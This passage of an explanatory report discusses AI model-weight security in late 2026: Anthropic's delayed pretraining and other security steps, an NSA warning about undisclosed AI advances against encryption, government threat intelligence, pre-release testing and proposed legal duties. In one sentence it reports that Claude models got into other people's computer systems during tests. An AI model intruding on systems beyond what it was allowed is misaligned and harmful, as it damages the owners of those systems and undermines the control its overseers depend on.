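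She also learns less from her colleagues. The colleague who explained a new training method on Slack may no longer be allowed to tell her about it, because she isn't on that project. If she is working on the same problem, she may spend a month repeating an experiment that he knows has failed.

The company can't isolate the servers that handle customer requests, because they have to exchange data with the outside world. To protect those servers, it has to rely on confidential computing and limits on outgoing data. It could reduce the burden on research by applying the strictest rules only to its newest models and letting Ruta do most of her work on older or smaller ones. AI can also now write some of the replacement software, which RAND could not count on in 2024.

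### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November 2026, four days before the Financial Times story, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced several changes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay mostly about slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Some of the changes are meant to prevent theft, while others concern how models behave or how fast they improve.

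The best-known change belongs to both groups. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company wanted time to strengthen security and improve alignment, which means making a model act in line with human values and intentions. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the work had not gone well enough by January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he also said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it.

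Delaying the start of training makes sense as a security measure. There are no weights to steal until training begins, and a company can rebuild an empty cluster much more easily than one in the middle of a months-long run.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number means little unless we know how serious the problems were. The company also set up tightly restricted computing clusters to make weights harder to steal, which brings part of its work closer to SL4.

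Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which closes the route that attackers used in the LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack cases. But new software has its own faults, and Anthropic will have to find them without the thousands of outside users who test a popular package.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from its training and model-serving teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in total, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Neither figure shows how many will work on preventing theft.

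The other steps have different aims. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making models more capable. It is holding back the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better, and is giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Despite the word "security" in its title, Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) deals with Claude models that got into other people's computer systems during tests. That problem calls for control over what models do, and better protection of the weights would not have prevented it.

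Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The delay's value for security depends instead on what Anthropic's engineers get done before January.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, which told investors that the company was postponing training by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic could face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real. The filing date also suggests that theft was already a reason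 for the delay before Amodei presented it as an example to the industry.

### Secrets about encryption

On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, which keeps bank payments and diplomatic messages private. In a joint statement with other American officials, it added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. Gupta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, but the officials' wording, as Daily Sabah reports it, doesn't establish that anyone has a working tool.

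Such discoveries could make an AI company worth attacking even for a state that has no use for its models. Intelligence services record encrypted messages they can't yet read, hoping to decrypt them later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". If a service has stored years of another country's diplomatic messages, a new method of breaking the encryption might let it read all of them. The other country can protect its future messages by switching to stronger encryption, but not the ones already recorded.

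The services that collect such archives are among the most capable attackers in RAND's scheme. Some of them may have seen AI companies as ordinary commercial targets. The public warning alerted them to something else to look for, but it also gave banks and governments more reason to hurry with the switch.

Limits on outgoing data protect a mathematical method as poorly as they protect a training method. Even under RAND's SL4 limit, a thief could send out a one-megabyte paper, long enough for a detailed proof, in about ten minutes. The discovery may also be stored in several places, such as the record of the AI's work and the researchers' notes and messages.

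A company can reduce the danger by keeping all of these on isolated computers and telling very few people. Publishing the method would leave nothing to steal but would give it to every attacker at once. Waiting to publish until most important systems have switched to stronger encryption would be safer for their owners, but the company would have to guard the secret until then. OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on the advances in cryptography on 5 December, and both have called for a faster switch.

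### Threat intelligence from governments

Governments know things about foreign spies that companies can't find out. An intelligence agency may have learned which supplier a rival service has corrupted, or which engineer it plans to approach. Rosen argues that AI companies need access to classified threat assessments and to the government's security specialists. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the defence department, intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre write common guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. This prototype could show companies which parts of SL4 and SL5 work before each spends billions on its own version.

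Classified information is hard to use, however. A company can show it only to staff with a security clearance, and many of the engineers who would have to act on it are foreign citizens. A warning that leaves out everything classified may be too vague to help. Closer ties would also give intelligence agencies more influence over private companies and perhaps access to their customers' data.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a partnership between government and industry despite such risks. According to a summary, reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a huge investment, which a company has little commercial reason to make alone.

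Companies also don't need a secret briefing to fix ordinary mistakes. OpenAI could have stopped its forum's sign-in tokens from working elsewhere, and LiteLLM could have cancelled its leaked key, with information they already had. Neuberger's complaint that the laboratories could do a lot more applies most clearly to such failures.

### Testing before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models, focused mainly on cybersecurity and national security, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). A developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it. If officials find that the model is unusually good at hacking or designing weapons, they learn how much harm a thief could do with it and can decide how urgently its developer needs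 help.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubted that early access would achieve much. When researchers report a software flaw before publishing it, the maker has time to fix it. Thickstun asked Insurance Journal (2026) what the government planned to do with a model it received 30 days early.

The timing is a more basic weakness for preventing theft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then the weights may have been on the company's servers for months, and a model kept for internal use might never be submitted. If the government receives its own copy of the weights, thieves also have another target. Testing the model through a hardened interface would avoid the need for that copy.

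Tests of a model don't reveal how well its developer protects it. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could take a company's unpublished methods even if the company never builds or releases a dangerous model. To find weaknesses in the company's defences, the government would have to test them directly, for example by hiring people to try to break in.

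Fortune's source also said that the framework does not clearly define which models count as state-of-the-art or as a national security risk. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that the United States still has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models, TechCentral.ie reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but that this too was voluntary.

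### Legal duties

Neuberger wants the law to require better security, and Amodei agrees in some respects. He proposes that frontier companies assess their security risks each time they start training a new model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Regulators could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. These rules would cover models that are never released to the public, which a pre-release test would not. Congress would have to pass a law first, since the June order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

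The best argument for a legal duty is that security slows a company down, so one that moves to SL4 alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The harm from a stolen model, meanwhile, would fall mostly on other people. If the law puts the same burden on every frontier company, none of them loses ground to the others by being careful.

They could still lose ground to China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months and strict security would shorten it to six, while a theft would eliminate it. If strict security reliably prevented theft, it would preserve more of the lead on average when the chance of a theft without it was above one in three. This comparison leaves out the danger of someone using a stolen model to make weapons, which would justify strict security at a much lower chance of theft.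 But it also assumes that the measures work against the strongest states, which some of RAND's experts doubted.

Rules can also produce paperwork without improving security. Mowshowitz supports independent audits, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he asks who would do them and decide whether a risk report was good enough. He worries that a company could meet the requirements on paper without taking them seriously. He thinks Anthropic already writes one document to satisfy California's AI law and another that reflects what it really does. A detailed law might also go out of date quickly and leave companies spending money on obsolete defences.

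Amodei and Mowshowitz both want companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the rules. The threat of lawsuits could encourage companies to do more than the rules require. But if a state stole a model, victims of an attack might struggle to prove that the model had been used in it. Mowshowitz doubts that liability would be enough by itself.

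Anthropic's position on legislation is not entirely clear. Diario TI cites a TechCrunch report that a draft bill from the company, which became public in October, would have overridden state AI laws. But in his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

A duty to report break-ins would cost much less than SL4, and a lack of reports would be better evidence that companies had found no break-ins. Companies could report confidentially to a government agency, so that thieves would not learn what the victim had noticed, but the public would have to trust the agency to act. The law would also have to define serious theft. If it covered only weights and customer data, a company could still keep quiet about an intruder who had copied its researchers' discussions, as OpenAI did in 2023.
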